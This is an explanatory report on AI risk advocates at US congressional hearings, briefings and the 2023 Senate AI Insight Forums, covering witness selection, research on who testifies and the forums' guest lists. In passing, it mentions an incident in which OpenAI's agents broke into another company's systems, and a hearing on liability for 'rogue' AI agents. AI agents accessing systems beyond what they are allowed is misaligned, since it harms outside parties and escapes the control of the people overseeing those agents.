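# AI Risk Advocates at Congressional Hearings and the Senate AI Insight Forums, 2023 to 2026

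## Hearings, forums and the people counted as AI risk advocates

Since 2023, the United States Congress has taken advice on artificial intelligence from company heads, academics, trade unions, civil rights groups and a smaller set of people who warn that the technology could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Members of this last group have testified before committees, joined closed Senate discussions in late 2023 and briefed senators privately. People disagree about whether this has changed what Congress does. Taking part can give outsiders a say over a law, but lawmakers can also use their presence to show a range of opinion and then write the law they had already planned.

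In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Nearly 34,000 people had signed by December, according to Miller's (2023) *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* on the website Tech Policy Press. A second statement that year ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* reports that its signatories included hundreds of researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People often say that the AI risk camp lost its credibility in Washington because of two episodes linked to effective altruism, a charitable movement that also paid for much research on AI risk. The first was the collapse in November 2022 of the cryptocurrency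 exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to the movement. The second came a year later, when OpenAI's board, which included people with ties to the movement, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. The Senate nevertheless held its forum on "doomsday scenarios" about two weeks after Altman's return.

### Committees and party control

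A bill must pass both chambers of Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate. Committees, which each cover a subject such as commerce or the judiciary, do most of the early work on bills, along with their subcommittees. The party with more seats in a chamber is the majority, and its members chair the committees there. The other party's leader on a committee is the ranking member. The chair must approve a hearing and sends the formal letters of invitation, according to the staff checklist in *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research office. The chair's party picks the majority witnesses, and the other party picks the minority witnesses.

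In 2023 and 2024 Democrats controlled the Senate and Republicans the House. Republicans took the Senate and kept the House in the 2024 elections (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*), so they have controlled both chambers through 2025 and 2026. Democrats won both back in November 2026 (MPR News, 2026, *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress*), but their majorities do not begin until January 2027.

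In September 2023, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was ranking member of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee and was working on AI legislation with its Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley is the chairman and uses the hearing to promote his own bill, which would make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents. Much of his party disagrees with him, but as chairman he can still hold hearings on the subject.

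### Three ways to be heard

A hearing is a formal committee session. Committees in both chambers must keep hearings open to the public and the press unless they close them under set procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026). Witnesses testify only by invitation. In the Senate, they generally submit a written statement at least a day ahead, give a short oral version and then answer questions. Senators usually take turns by party and seniority, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide to witness testimony, though some committees go by order of arrival, and some limit each senator to five minutes per witness in the first round. Senators often send further questions in writing afterwards. The House also has a five-minute rule, which Carr (2006) lists among the basic regulations for its committees in *Hearings in the House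 of Representatives*.

After an open hearing, a Senate committee must post a transcript or recording within 21 business days, and it usually prints the written statements as well. Most Senate committees need only one member in the room to take testimony, so there may be few senators present to hear it.

Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was then Senate majority leader, argued that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough for AI, and the Insight Forums were designed to work differently. He hosted nine forums between 13 September and 6 December 2023 with the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich. In *2023's most pleasant surprise*, Lazzaro (2023) counted 165 guests in total. Because the hosts were not a committee, the Senate's rules on open hearings, minority witnesses and posted transcripts did not apply. The forums were open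 to other senators and staff but closed to reporters and the public.

VentureBeat reported that Schumer planned for the guests to talk to one another while senators and their staffs "just listen", and he held his colleagues to that at the first forum. "I’m a U.S. senator and I don't get to ask questions," Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained to Raw Story. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* objected that prepared remarks from chief executives do little to help lawmakers dig into the issues. The hosts later loosened the format. Mike Capps, a software executive at the seventh forum, told Lazzaro that the strength of the senators' questions surprised him. Schumer opened the eighth by asking all seventeen guests for their p(doom), the probability a person gives to AI ending in catastrophe, and gave each of them thirty seconds or less.

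The public record of the forums is incomplete. Schumer's office published guests' statements under their names, as in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, and Miller's tracker has the guest lists. Accounts of the conversation itself come from people who were there, including a guest at the first forum who would speak to Fortune (2023) only anonymously because of the forum's rules. Hawley stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) still criticize Schumer for the secrecy. They had written to him in June 2023 to ask for public hearings, and they blame the closed doors in part for the failure of the AI bills that followed, since neither the press nor the public understood the proposals well. Capps thought the privacy helped, because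 no senator was playing to the cameras. He may well be right about the quality of the talk, but outsiders cannot check whether any senator followed up on a point that an AI risk advocate made.

A briefing is the least structured of the three. It is informal and usually private, held for members or staff, and leaves no official record. A single senator can arrange one. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, invited his colleagues by letter to an hour-long briefing by three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk; and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The date, time and speakers became public because Curi (2026) saw the letter and reported on it in *Scoop*. No rule sets who may ask questions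 at a briefing or in what order. The public depends largely on participants for accounts of what happened, and they have their own reasons to call it a success. Tegmark soon explained why he thought lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously in an interview with Cirrone (2026), *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*.

### Who counts as an AI risk advocate

How often Congress hears from AI risk advocates depends on who counts as one. The narrow count includes people whose main public work is reducing catastrophic or extinction risk from AI and who are not employed by a company that develops AI models. The wide count adds AI company leaders and safety staff who warn publicly of catastrophic risk. Neither count includes AI ethics and civil rights witnesses, who are mainly concerned with present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and loss of privacy.

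Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which exists to work on the danger of AI beyond human control, so he is in the narrow count. So are Tegmark and two computer science professors, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who signed the pause letter and have made the danger their main public cause. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended the same forum as Bourgon, Bengio and Russell but belongs only in the wide count. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, who spoke at the elections forum about robocalls meant to keep Black Americans from voting by mail, is a civil rights witness. Okezue Bell, president of the group Fidutam, is harder to place because he argued at the eighth forum that discrimination and disinformation could snowball into existential risks. He is grouped with Hewitt because his argument started from present harms.

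Four better-known people are harder.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns of catastrophe as plainly as many campaigners do, and his company presents safety as its reason for existing. The wide count therefore includes him, but the narrow one does not because his company sells AI. The wide count also includes Altman because he signed the extinction statement, so it mixes people who want strict rules with people whose companies would have to follow them. It is a fair measure of how often Congress heard the warning, but it cannot show how often Congress heard from anyone independent of the industry.

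Helen Toner is a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, and sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman. Her research covers China, military uses of AI and regulation in general as well as catastrophic risk, which is hardly her main work, so she is not in the narrow count. She fits the wide count if it includes former company insiders who speak about what they saw there. It should include them, because their inside knowledge is usually why they are invited. Hinton, also a former insider, is in the narrow count because he left Google in 2023 and has spent much of his time since on warnings. Employment is judged by the job a person held on the day they appeared.

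Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, signed the pause letter and has called for new regulators, which puts him close to the advocates on policy. But he mainly argues that current systems are unreliable and that companies oversell them, so he falls outside both counts. Signing the letter is not enough to classify him as an advocate, since Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed it.

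Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, who attended the first forum, is the hardest person to classify. He became known for campaigning against social media companies and their hold on people's attention, and since 2023 he has often spoken about AI, including its worst outcomes. He is outside the narrow count because catastrophic risk is part of his broader case about technology and society, and outside the wide count because he doesn't work for an AI company. Someone else could reasonably include him.

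The strict test of "main public work" leaves out some people who did warn about AI risk at the hearings and forums, so it makes advocates look fewer and more outnumbered than a looser test would. Because each guest list included only a handful of advocates, one disputed name can change the apparent balance, and it is safer to name the borderline witnesses than to give only a total.

### Access, influence and token seats

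Access means being heard by lawmakers, whether at their invitation or the speaker's request. Influence means causing lawmakers to act differently than they otherwise would have. A token witness is someone a committee invites for the appearance of balance, without intending the testimony to affect the result.

Access to a congressional hearing does not guarantee influence over legislation. According to the Congressional Research Service, committees often use what they hear to shape legislation, but no rule requires them to base a bill on testimony or to take up a bill at all after a hearing. Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but they may also invite people from only one side. Tokenism is harder to establish than access or influence because it depends on intent, and a committee has no reason to admit to it. An outnumbered witness may have been invited because the chair wants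 to hear the minority view.

So the evidence has to be indirect. The two readings of a seat predict different things at each step:

| Step | If seats reflect influence | If seats are tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | Committees call the same advocates back | Advocates appear once, or when a panel needs a contrast |
| Seats | Advocates hold a real share of the panel | Other witnesses far outnumber them |
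| Questions | Members question them at length and follow up | Members direct their questions to others |
| Bills | Their specific requests turn up in the text | The text contains nothing they asked for |

All of these signs are imperfect evidence of influence. Senators were not free to speak at the first Insight Forum, so their silence there doesn't show whether they were interested. Long questioning at a hearing is better evidence, but committee staff often draft the questions, and a member may read them out without caring about the answers. Bills are a better measure than laws because so few AI bills of any kind have passed that counting only laws would suggest almost nobody had influence. Hickok and Rotenberg list proposals on election deepfakes, high-risk systems and personal data that all failed despite support from both parties.

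The bigger problem is that every sign of influence is also consistent with a lawmaker who already agreed. Sanders had proposed legislation to pause AI development before he called his briefing, and Tegmark had helped write the 2023 letter asking for a pause. To someone who saw only the September 2026 briefing, Tegmark would have seemed to persuade Sanders. Perhaps Tegmark's campaign did persuade him earlier, or perhaps Sanders picked speakers who would help him persuade other senators. The order of events helps distinguish influence from prior agreement. A request that first appears in testimony and later, in similar detail, in a bill is much stronger evidence of influence than general agreement between a witness and the senator who invited them.

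People can also influence Congress without taking part in a hearing or forum. In a letter to his colleagues, Sanders cited a viral post by Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic because he believed that neither it nor OpenAI, his former employer, took the dangers seriously. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reported that growing numbers of lawmakers were calling for new rules that same week, after two Anthropic researchers publicly warned of human extinction. If those calls lead to a bill, a count of witnesses will leave out some of the people who influenced it.

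## How Congress chooses its witnesses

Witnesses testify only by invitation, so an AI risk advocate needs someone on the committee to want them there. That person is usually the chair, though the other party has some power to insist on its own witnesses. Both sides rely on staff to find people.

### From a staff list to an invitation

A Congressional Research Service checklist for Senate staff (2009) starts with a memorandum to the chair that covers the reasons for holding the hearing, its intended outcome, possible witnesses and "political considerations". Staff look for witnesses and often interview them before the chair invites anyone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). A committee therefore usually has a fair idea of what a witness will say, so a chair who agrees with a witness at a hearing may not have been persuaded by the testimony.

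The chair has the final say on witnesses, though other majority members can recommend people, according to *How Are Politicians Informed?* by the political scientists Ban, Park and You. The Senate Finance Committee is unusual in letting every member choose witnesses. The chair's invitation letter gives the subject, date and place, and may limit the length of the oral statement. House committees also require witnesses from outside government to submit a CV and a list of recent federal grants.

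A committee can invite as many witnesses as it likes and decides the order in which they speak. Staff can schedule one witness right after another so that the second can answer the first, and they place celebrities carefully because cameras follow them. A famous scientist may therefore get a prominent seat for the press coverage, whether or not the chair intends to act on the advice. *The Role and Contribution of Academic Researchers in Congressional Hearings*, a study of how legislators talk to academic witnesses, found that members treat them both as independent experts and as people who can confirm members' existing preferences.

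### The other party's witnesses

Until 1970, the minority party relied on custom to get its witnesses heard. The Legislative Reorganization Act of that year gave minority members of a committee the right to call witnesses of their choosing on at least one day of a hearing, if a majority of them ask the chair before the hearing ends. Both chambers adopted the rule, though the Senate exempts its Appropriations Committee.

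The parties seldom invoke the minority witness rule. In most hearings the majority invites the minority's witnesses after some negotiation, and the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) describes the rule as a "backstop" in case the majority refuses. Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee used it in June 2005, when the committee was considering renewing the Patriot Act, and Democrats on the Financial Services Committee used it in April 2017.

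The right to call minority witnesses belongs to a majority of the minority members, so one member who takes AI risk seriously cannot use it alone. The chair sets the day and place and decides whether these witnesses appear singly or as a panel. The committee can add majority witnesses on another day, and it need not hear testimony outside the announced subject. At a hearing on AI in banking, for example, a chair could cut short a minority witness who wanted to discuss human extinction.

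The rule does not set a ratio of majority to minority witnesses for an ordinary panel, so the parties negotiate it. An advocate invited by the minority may be outnumbered simply because the minority had only one seat to fill.

### Refusals and subpoenas

Anyone invited to testify can decline, including witnesses picked by the minority. Few do, according to the Congressional Research Service, because most see testifying as a good way to publicize their views. Advocates who suspect they were invited as a token still have that reason to accept, so their continued acceptance doesn't show that they have influence.

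If someone refuses to testify or hand over documents, the committee can legally order them to do so with a subpoena. In 2025 and 2026, most House committees let the chair authorize a subpoena alone, often after consulting or notifying the ranking member, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026). Most Senate chairs need the ranking member to agree. On the Senate Commerce Committee, the chair can go ahead if the ranking member has not objected within 72 hours, and a committee vote can override an objection.

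A House committee needs the authority of the full House to enforce a subpoena, and it can recommend that the House hold anyone who defies the subpoena in contempt. Witnesses can rarely get a court to review a subpoena before enforcement begins, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's guide *The Power to Investigate*.

Committees mostly use subpoenas in investigations. Advocates want to testify, so subpoenas probably matter more for company executives who would rather not discuss safety in public. The minority has a right to call witnesses, but if an executive declines its invitation, the committee does not have to issue a subpoena.

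### Who testified between 1960 and 2018

The procedure leaves committees almost free to choose, so their past choices are the best guide to what is normal. Ban and colleagues assembled the largest record of these choices, covering 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings of House, Senate and joint standing committees from 1960 to 2018. They took names and affiliations from a commercial archive of hearings and matched the affiliations to their own list of more than a million organizations, built from lobbying records, donation data and government directories. A later version of the data, in *Who Testifies in Congress?* (Ban, Park and You 2024), starts in 1961 and has slightly lower totals.

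They then sorted the witnesses into 18 types. About 3% of witnesses had a name but no affiliation in the record, so the shares below cover the other 732,021.

| Witness type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucrats (federal agency officials) | 24.98% | Department of Defense |
| State and local government | 10.56% | A mayor |
| Congress and its own agencies | 9.81% | Congressional Budget Office |
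| Membership associations | 9.44% | Veterans of Foreign Wars |
| Corporations | 8.85% | Ford |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.45% | MIT |
| Nonprofits | 7.52% | Environmental Defense Fund |
| Trade associations | 6.48% | Chamber of Commerce |

The other ten types, which include private citizens (2.77%) and labor unions (2.29%), make up about 14% together.

AI risk advocates are not a separate witness type. Most would count as either think tank and university witnesses or nonprofit witnesses, and for some the choice is arbitrary. Max Tegmark is both an MIT professor and a campaigner, so his type would depend on which affiliation the record gave. The two types together account for 16% of witnesses, so one such witness on a panel of six would be ordinary, whatever that person's views. Heads of AI companies would count as corporate witnesses, like those from Ford.

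The mix of witnesses varies a lot between committees. Officials dominate at the House committees on armed services and foreign affairs, while business witnesses have more of the seats at Energy and Commerce. The share of witnesses from think tanks and universities has risen gradually, so the 8.45% average is probably too low a baseline for the 2020s. The total number of witnesses has fallen sharply. The House heard 29,665 in the Congress of 1977 to 1979, and by the end of the period Congress was hearing about a fifth as many as at its peak. In *Where Have All the Experts Gone?*, a study of the national security committees from 1995 to 2020, Drezner and Fowler (2025) attributed the limited openings for experts to time constraints and routine duties. Polarization had some effect on how many witnesses appeared but less on what type of expert they were.

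Ban and colleagues tested whether the type of witness affects what members hear by searching House transcripts from 1997 to 2016 for 134 word stems and symbols, such as "estim", "data" and the percent sign, that tend to mark factual, checkable statements. Officials and researchers used them at the highest rate, and private citizens and religious groups at the lowest. In testimony of average length (1,923 words), officials used about 32 more of them than private citizens did. The measure is rough. It had a correlation of 0.6 with human readers' judgments of 100 sample paragraphs, and because the list includes the stem "risk", an AI risk advocate would score well almost automatically.

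### Bills, divided government and a lost advisory office

Ban and colleagues argue that committees want this kind of analytical information more at some times than at others, depending largely on party interest. They tested this in three ways, using House hearings on legislation and policy but not those on oversight, investigations or nominations.

One test compared hearings on a specific bill with hearings on a subject in general. The regression controlled for the committee, the policy area and the Congress, and for features such as committee size and the ideological distance between the chair and the rest of the House. Committees invited more witnesses, from a wider range of types, to hearings on a bill. The measure of range is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each type, so a panel of four officials scores 0 and a panel of four witnesses of different types scores 0.75. Unions, trade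 associations and membership associations had larger shares at hearings on a bill, while federal officials, corporations, and think tanks and universities had larger shares at general hearings.

They argue that a chair without a bill is still learning about the subject, while a chair with a bill wants to know who will support it and who will fight it. This is plausible, but the data do not show anyone's motives. Chairs decide whether to attach a bill, so hearings with and without bills may differ in ways that the regression misses.

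A second test compared Congresses under the same president with and without divided government, which here means that the president's party does not control the House. Under divided government, the share of witnesses who were federal officials fell by 2.6 percentage points, while the share from think tanks and universities rose by two points, from an average of 9.3%. The share from Congress's own staff and agencies rose by about one point. The study's explanation is that majority members distrust experts who answer to the other party's president and look for substitutes. In support of this, the share of officials fell on issues that the president had stressed in State of the Union speeches and hardly fell on others.

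Republicans controlled the House under Joe Biden, a Democrat, in 2023 and 2024, and have controlled it under Donald Trump, a Republican, since 2025. If the pattern held, House committees would have invited slightly more researchers in the first two years, whatever their members thought about AI. But the difference is only two percentage points, or one witness in fifty, so a big change in the make-up of AI panels would need some other cause.

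The last test concerned the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress set up in 1972 to advise it on new technology. A new Republican majority in the House abolished it in 1995. Committees had used it very unevenly. From 1990 to 1995 the House small business committee requested one report, while Energy and Commerce and the science committee requested 55. Ban and colleagues treated the last two as the committees most exposed to the closure and compared them with the rest of the House over the three Congresses before it and the three from 1995 on. This difference-in-differences design tests whether the gap between the two groups changed when the office closed.

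Before 1995, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities moved in parallel in the two exposed committees and the others. After that, the share in the exposed committees fell relative to the others by at least 24% of its earlier average of 7.3%, and it stayed lower. The total number of witnesses in the exposed committees also dropped, but it recovered in later Congresses.

The paper suggests that these committees could not replace their own lost experts by calling more outside ones, because finding and preparing technical witnesses takes time and the same reform cut committee staff throughout the House. The exposed group had only two committees, though, so something else particular to them in those years could have caused part of the drop. If the explanation is right, committees short of staff time probably favor technical witnesses whom staff already know or can easily find,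 such as scientists who campaign in public.

### Academics and new subjects

In *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, Dye asks why committees keep inviting professors when academic work is slow and hard to read, and think tanks and agencies offer lawmakers something quicker and clearer. He argues that professors can spend years on a problem Congress has never discussed because other academics, not politicians, judge their work. A think tank needs to show donors that lawmakers use its work, so it tends to wait until politicians are paying attention to a problem. When a new problem reaches Congress, professors are therefore among the few people who know about it. Once others catch up, committees turn to whoever is easiest to follow.

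To test this, Dye needed to measure how new an issue was. He used the short summaries that the Policy Agendas Project, an academic database, gives for every hearing. The project also sorts hearings into 20 broad topics. He compared each summary with those of earlier hearings on the same topic in three ways:

- He counted the words that had never appeared before in that topic. "Blockchain" would have been one when cryptocurrency first came up.
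- He averaged how often the summary's words had appeared in the past and took the logarithm. A hearing that reuses familiar words, such as "emissions" in environmental policy, scores high and counts as established.
- He used a language model to turn each summary into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that reflects its meaning. Novelty is then 1 − (v · m)/(‖v‖‖m‖), where v is the vector for the hearing and m is the average vector for the topic over the previous five Congresses. This keeps a mere change of wording, such as from "global warming" to "climate change", from looking like a new subject.

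He counted as academic witnesses only researchers at universities in the top US category for research activity. He left out presidents, provosts and deans, who usually speak for their institutions. That gave him 22,747 academic witnesses from 1969 to 2021. They appeared at 21% of hearings and made up 18% of the panel at those hearings, or roughly 4% of the average panel across all hearings. This is lower than the 8.45% in the table partly because his count excludes think tanks.

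On all three measures, academics had a larger share of the panel when the issue was newer. The models covered more than 56,000 hearings and controlled for the committee, topic, Congress, type of hearing and chair's party. In Dye's predictions for the House science committee, each additional new word went with about one more percentage point. Moving from a fairly familiar hearing to a fairly unfamiliar one on the vector measure (one standard deviation below the mean to one above) went with about six more points. The size of the effect depends on a committee's starting share of academics. From a starting share of 4%, the same coefficient adds only about a point and a half.

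Think tanks and federal agencies showed the opposite pattern, making up a smaller share of witnesses on new issues and a larger share as those issues became routine. The results for Congress's own analytical agencies leaned the same way, though two of the three estimates were imprecise. This is useful for judging AI hearings because it suggests that committees facing a new issue want more professors for a while, rather than more experts of every kind.

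Social scientists give a small share of congressional testimony. Maher, Seguin and colleagues, in *Social scientists’ testimony before Congress in the United States between 1946-2016*, searched 879,960 testimonies for people with advanced degrees in anthropology, economics, political science, psychology or sociology, wherever they worked. They found 15,506 testimonies by 5,457 people, about 1.8% of the total. A growing number of these social scientists spoke for think tanks. Economists testified more than four times as often as political scientists and more than ten times as often as sociologists. The researchers note that this fits the claim that economists' arguments match how policymakers already think, but caution that their data cannot show what influence the testimony had.

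The party in charge seems to make little difference to academics' access. In *The Role of Experts in Policymaking*, Adair (2022) coded the education of 2,147 witnesses from 2001 to 2020 and found that people with academic training had extensive access under both parties. Ban and colleagues found that a Democratic House invited more witnesses from unions and fewer from trade associations than a Republican one, but about as many researchers.

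### What this means for early AI panels

Dye's data stop in 2021, before the hearings and forums that followed ChatGPT. But AI in 2023 was a clear example of a new issue, so committees would probably have invited many professors even if no member had worried about catastrophe. A panel with several academics, including one or two who warn of extinction, is therefore weak evidence that the AI risk camp had persuaded anyone.

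These studies all sort witnesses by employer, training or discipline, and none records their opinions. A committee that wants a computer scientist has hundreds to choose from, and most do not campaign about the risk of human extinction from AI. If committees repeatedly chose the ones who do, novelty would not explain it. Fame might, since staff look for well-known people.

An invitation to a hearing on a specific bill is also worth more than an invitation to a general one. Those are the hearings at which researchers usually lose ground to unions and trade associations, so an advocate who gets a seat there has overcome the usual pattern. (Whether the testimony then alters the bill is a separate question, with its own research.)

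The later years need the same care. As AI became a familiar subject, professors such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell would likely have lost seats to people from think tanks and agencies, even if lawmakers took the risk as seriously as before. Advocates who work at think tanks would likely have gained seats. If both groups lost seats, the growing familiarity of the subject would not explain it.

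## Who sat in the nine Insight Forums

Four senators ran the Insight Forums outside the committee system, so they could invite whomever they liked without the bargaining over majority and minority witnesses that shapes an ordinary hearing. The guest lists are therefore fairly direct evidence of whom the Senate's leaders on AI wanted to hear in late 2023.

### Why Schumer set hearings aside

Schumer announced the forums on 21 June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks to Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he argued that lawmakers needed a new process because AI changes so fast and Congress has so little experience legislating on it. He said hearings would still play an essential role, but that if Congress relied on them alone, AI would "have evolved into something new" before lawmakers acted, according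 to Nextgov's *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI* (2023). Axios (2023) reported that he also thought hearings were the wrong format for the subject.

Schumer left it to the committee chairs to propose bills. The forums would give them a "knowledge base", as he put it in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate’s First AI Insight Forum*. Committees had already held at least eight hearings on AI by early September. The argument about speed looks weaker in hindsight, since the forums ran until December and the hosts did not publish their conclusions until the following May.

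In the Senate AI roadmap, the hosts gave a more practical reason. Writing as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, they pointed out that AI doesn't fit within any one committee's jurisdiction. This matters a good deal to AI risk advocates because no committee is dedicated to human extinction.

Schumer put AI risk on the program months before any advocate sat in a forum. His June list of planned forums, which Miller reprinted, already included "Guarding against doomsday scenarios". The statement on extinction had come out about three weeks before his June speech and the pause letter about three months before, and he mentioned the letter when he opened the eighth forum. This suggests that advocates influenced him from outside the forums, but he could equally have picked up the idea from the company heads who signed the extinction statement. The public record doesn't settle which.

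### How the hosts picked their guests

Before the forums, the four hosts, two from each party, organized three AI briefings for their colleagues, the last of which was classified. They saw themselves as moderators of the forums and hoped that experts who rarely meet would challenge one another.

For each forum, the hosts wanted companies that build, deploy or use AI, from startups to established firms, along with suppliers of the hardware and software behind it, academics, and civil society, which included think tanks, unions and civil rights leaders. These are all types of employer. The hosts wrote nothing about balancing people who expect a catastrophe against people who don't, and they could meet their aim without inviting anyone who expects one. By the narrow count, they invited no AI risk advocate to seven of the nine forums.

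The first forum was the longest. Seddiq, in *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*, described the plan: two three-hour sessions, with Schumer moderating all 22 guests in the morning and Rounds taking over after lunch, when a few of the executives would leave and send in their deputies. The second forum lasted three hours. By the fourth, sixteen guests had two hours between them, and some felt rushed. (How much each guest got to say is a separate question, which depends on the format as much as on the guest list.)

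### 165 seats, 161 people

| Forum | Date in 2023 | Subject | Seats | Narrow count | Added by the wide count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Opening forum | 22 | None | Altman, Clark, Musk |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 | Tegmark | None |
| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 | None | None |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses | 16 | None | None |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | None | None |
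| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | None (Arnold borderline) | None |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | None | None |
| 8 | 6 December | Long-term risks | 17 | Bengio, Bourgon, Russell | Kaplan (Madry borderline) |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 | None | None |
| Total | | | 165 | 4 | 4 |

The official list for the first forum has 31 names. The press named 22 of them as guests. The other nine, whom the table omits, are colleagues from the same organizations, such as Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who attended along with its chief executive, Satya Nadella.

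The 165 seats went to 161 people. Leaving out the nine colleagues, the official lists show four people who each attended two forums. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, Alex Karp of the data company Palantir and Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association attended the first and ninth. Amanda Ballantyne, who runs the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of unions, attended the second and eighth. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs the Special Competitive Studies Project that Schmidt chairs, would be a fifth if the colleagues were counted, since he was one of them at the first forum. Miller wrote that only two speakers attended more than one forum and named one of them, Schmidt. None of the four was an AI risk advocate, and three of them came back to talk about national security.

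Miller also sorted the 108 guests at the first six forums by sector, counting 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including think tanks and unions) and 14 from academia. About 60% of the guests at the first forum were well-known figures from technology companies, which raised industry's overall share. In the next five forums, industry had roughly 36% of the seats.

The 36% business share is still high by the standards of Congress. In the data of Ban and colleagues, corporations and trade associations supplied about 15% of the witnesses at hearings between 1960 and 2018. But 45% of those witnesses were federal, state, local or congressional officials, and hardly any serving officials came to the forums. Among the remaining witnesses, the business share was about 28%, which is a fairer comparison. The relative difference was larger for unions. Miller counted thirteen union guests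 in the first seven forums, or 10% of the seats, against about 4% of the non-official witnesses at hearings. The categories don't match exactly, so small differences mean little, but the forums do seem to have favored both business and labor.

### Four advocates, or eight

By the narrow count, AI risk advocates held four of the 165 seats, or 2.4%. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute attended the second forum, and Yoshua Bengio, Malo Bourgon and Stuart Russell attended the eighth, which was about AI risk. The advocates held one of the 148 seats at the other eight forums. Microsoft also held four seats, with a different employee at each of the first, third, fifth and ninth forums.

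The borderline case is Mackenzie Arnold, who represented the Legal Priorities Project, a research group with an interest in long-term risks, at the sixth forum. Arnold argued that Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, shouldn't cover generative AI because it creates content of its own. Many consumer lawyers would agree, and the argument doesn't depend on a belief in catastrophe. Arnold counts as a fifth advocate if the test is the group's interests, but probably not if it is what the person mainly works on. Counting both Arnold and Tristan Harris, who attended the first forum, would bring the total to six, which is still under 4%.

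Tegmark's seat looks the most like a token. Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, gave the senators five policy recommendations. He sat among 21 guests, and they disagreed most sharply over how much regulation was reasonable. Another guest, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, had published a manifesto the week before that seemed to equate regulating AI with murder. The hosts' summary of the forum is nearly all about money. They wrote that every guest agreed on federal spending of at least $8 billion on AI research in fiscal year 2024, rising to $32 billion by 2026. They also listed immigration, digital infrastructure and worker involvement, but didn't mention catastrophic risk. The summary is only a few sentences long and leaves out most of what was said, though the hosts did choose which points to include.

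The wide count adds four people, for a total of eight. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Elon Musk, whom Seddiq called an "AI doomsdayer", attended the first forum. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic attended the eighth. Including Aleksander Madry, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, would bring the total to nine. His job was to prepare for severe risks from the company's models, but it is less clear that he warned the public about them.

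The first forum drew far more senators than any later one, but it included no one from the narrow count. Its warnings of catastrophe came from people who were building AI, and Harris came closest to being an independent voice on the subject. A senator who attended only that forum could have concluded that warnings about AI risk came from the industry itself.

### The forum on "doomsday scenarios"

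The eighth forum, on the morning of 6 December, had seventeen guests. Besides the three advocates, seven came from companies and investment firms: Kaplan, Madry, Martin Casado of Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andrew Ng of AI Fund, and the heads of a robotics company, a voice security company and a biosecurity consultancy. Ballantyne represented labor. Okezue Bell, Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society and the data scientist Renée Cummings were there mainly to discuss AI's present effects on society. The other three guests came from think tanks and a university. The advocates therefore had 18% of the seats at the forum on their own concern, or about a quarter if Kaplan is counted among them.

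In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) asked for "concrete and sober terms" and said the goal was not to cause panic. The first hour would be about risks and the second about solutions. He asked whether AI might help someone make a new pathogen, and whether other countries would hold back if the United States did. He also asked everyone to drop the usual comparisons, since he considered AI less innocuous than electricity and, in most uses, less dangerous than nuclear power.

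Then he asked each guest for two probabilities, their p(doom) and their "p(hope)", about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Some guests told Miller it was surreal to hear this in the Senate.

Bourgon put his p(doom) in double digits but saw little point in pinning it down. He said the odds of a coin flip (50%), two heads in a row (25%) or Russian roulette (17%) would all be unacceptable to him. Russell refused to give a number. He thought it was a mistake to ask for a forecast, as if about the weather, because the chance of catastrophe depends on what governments and companies decide to do.

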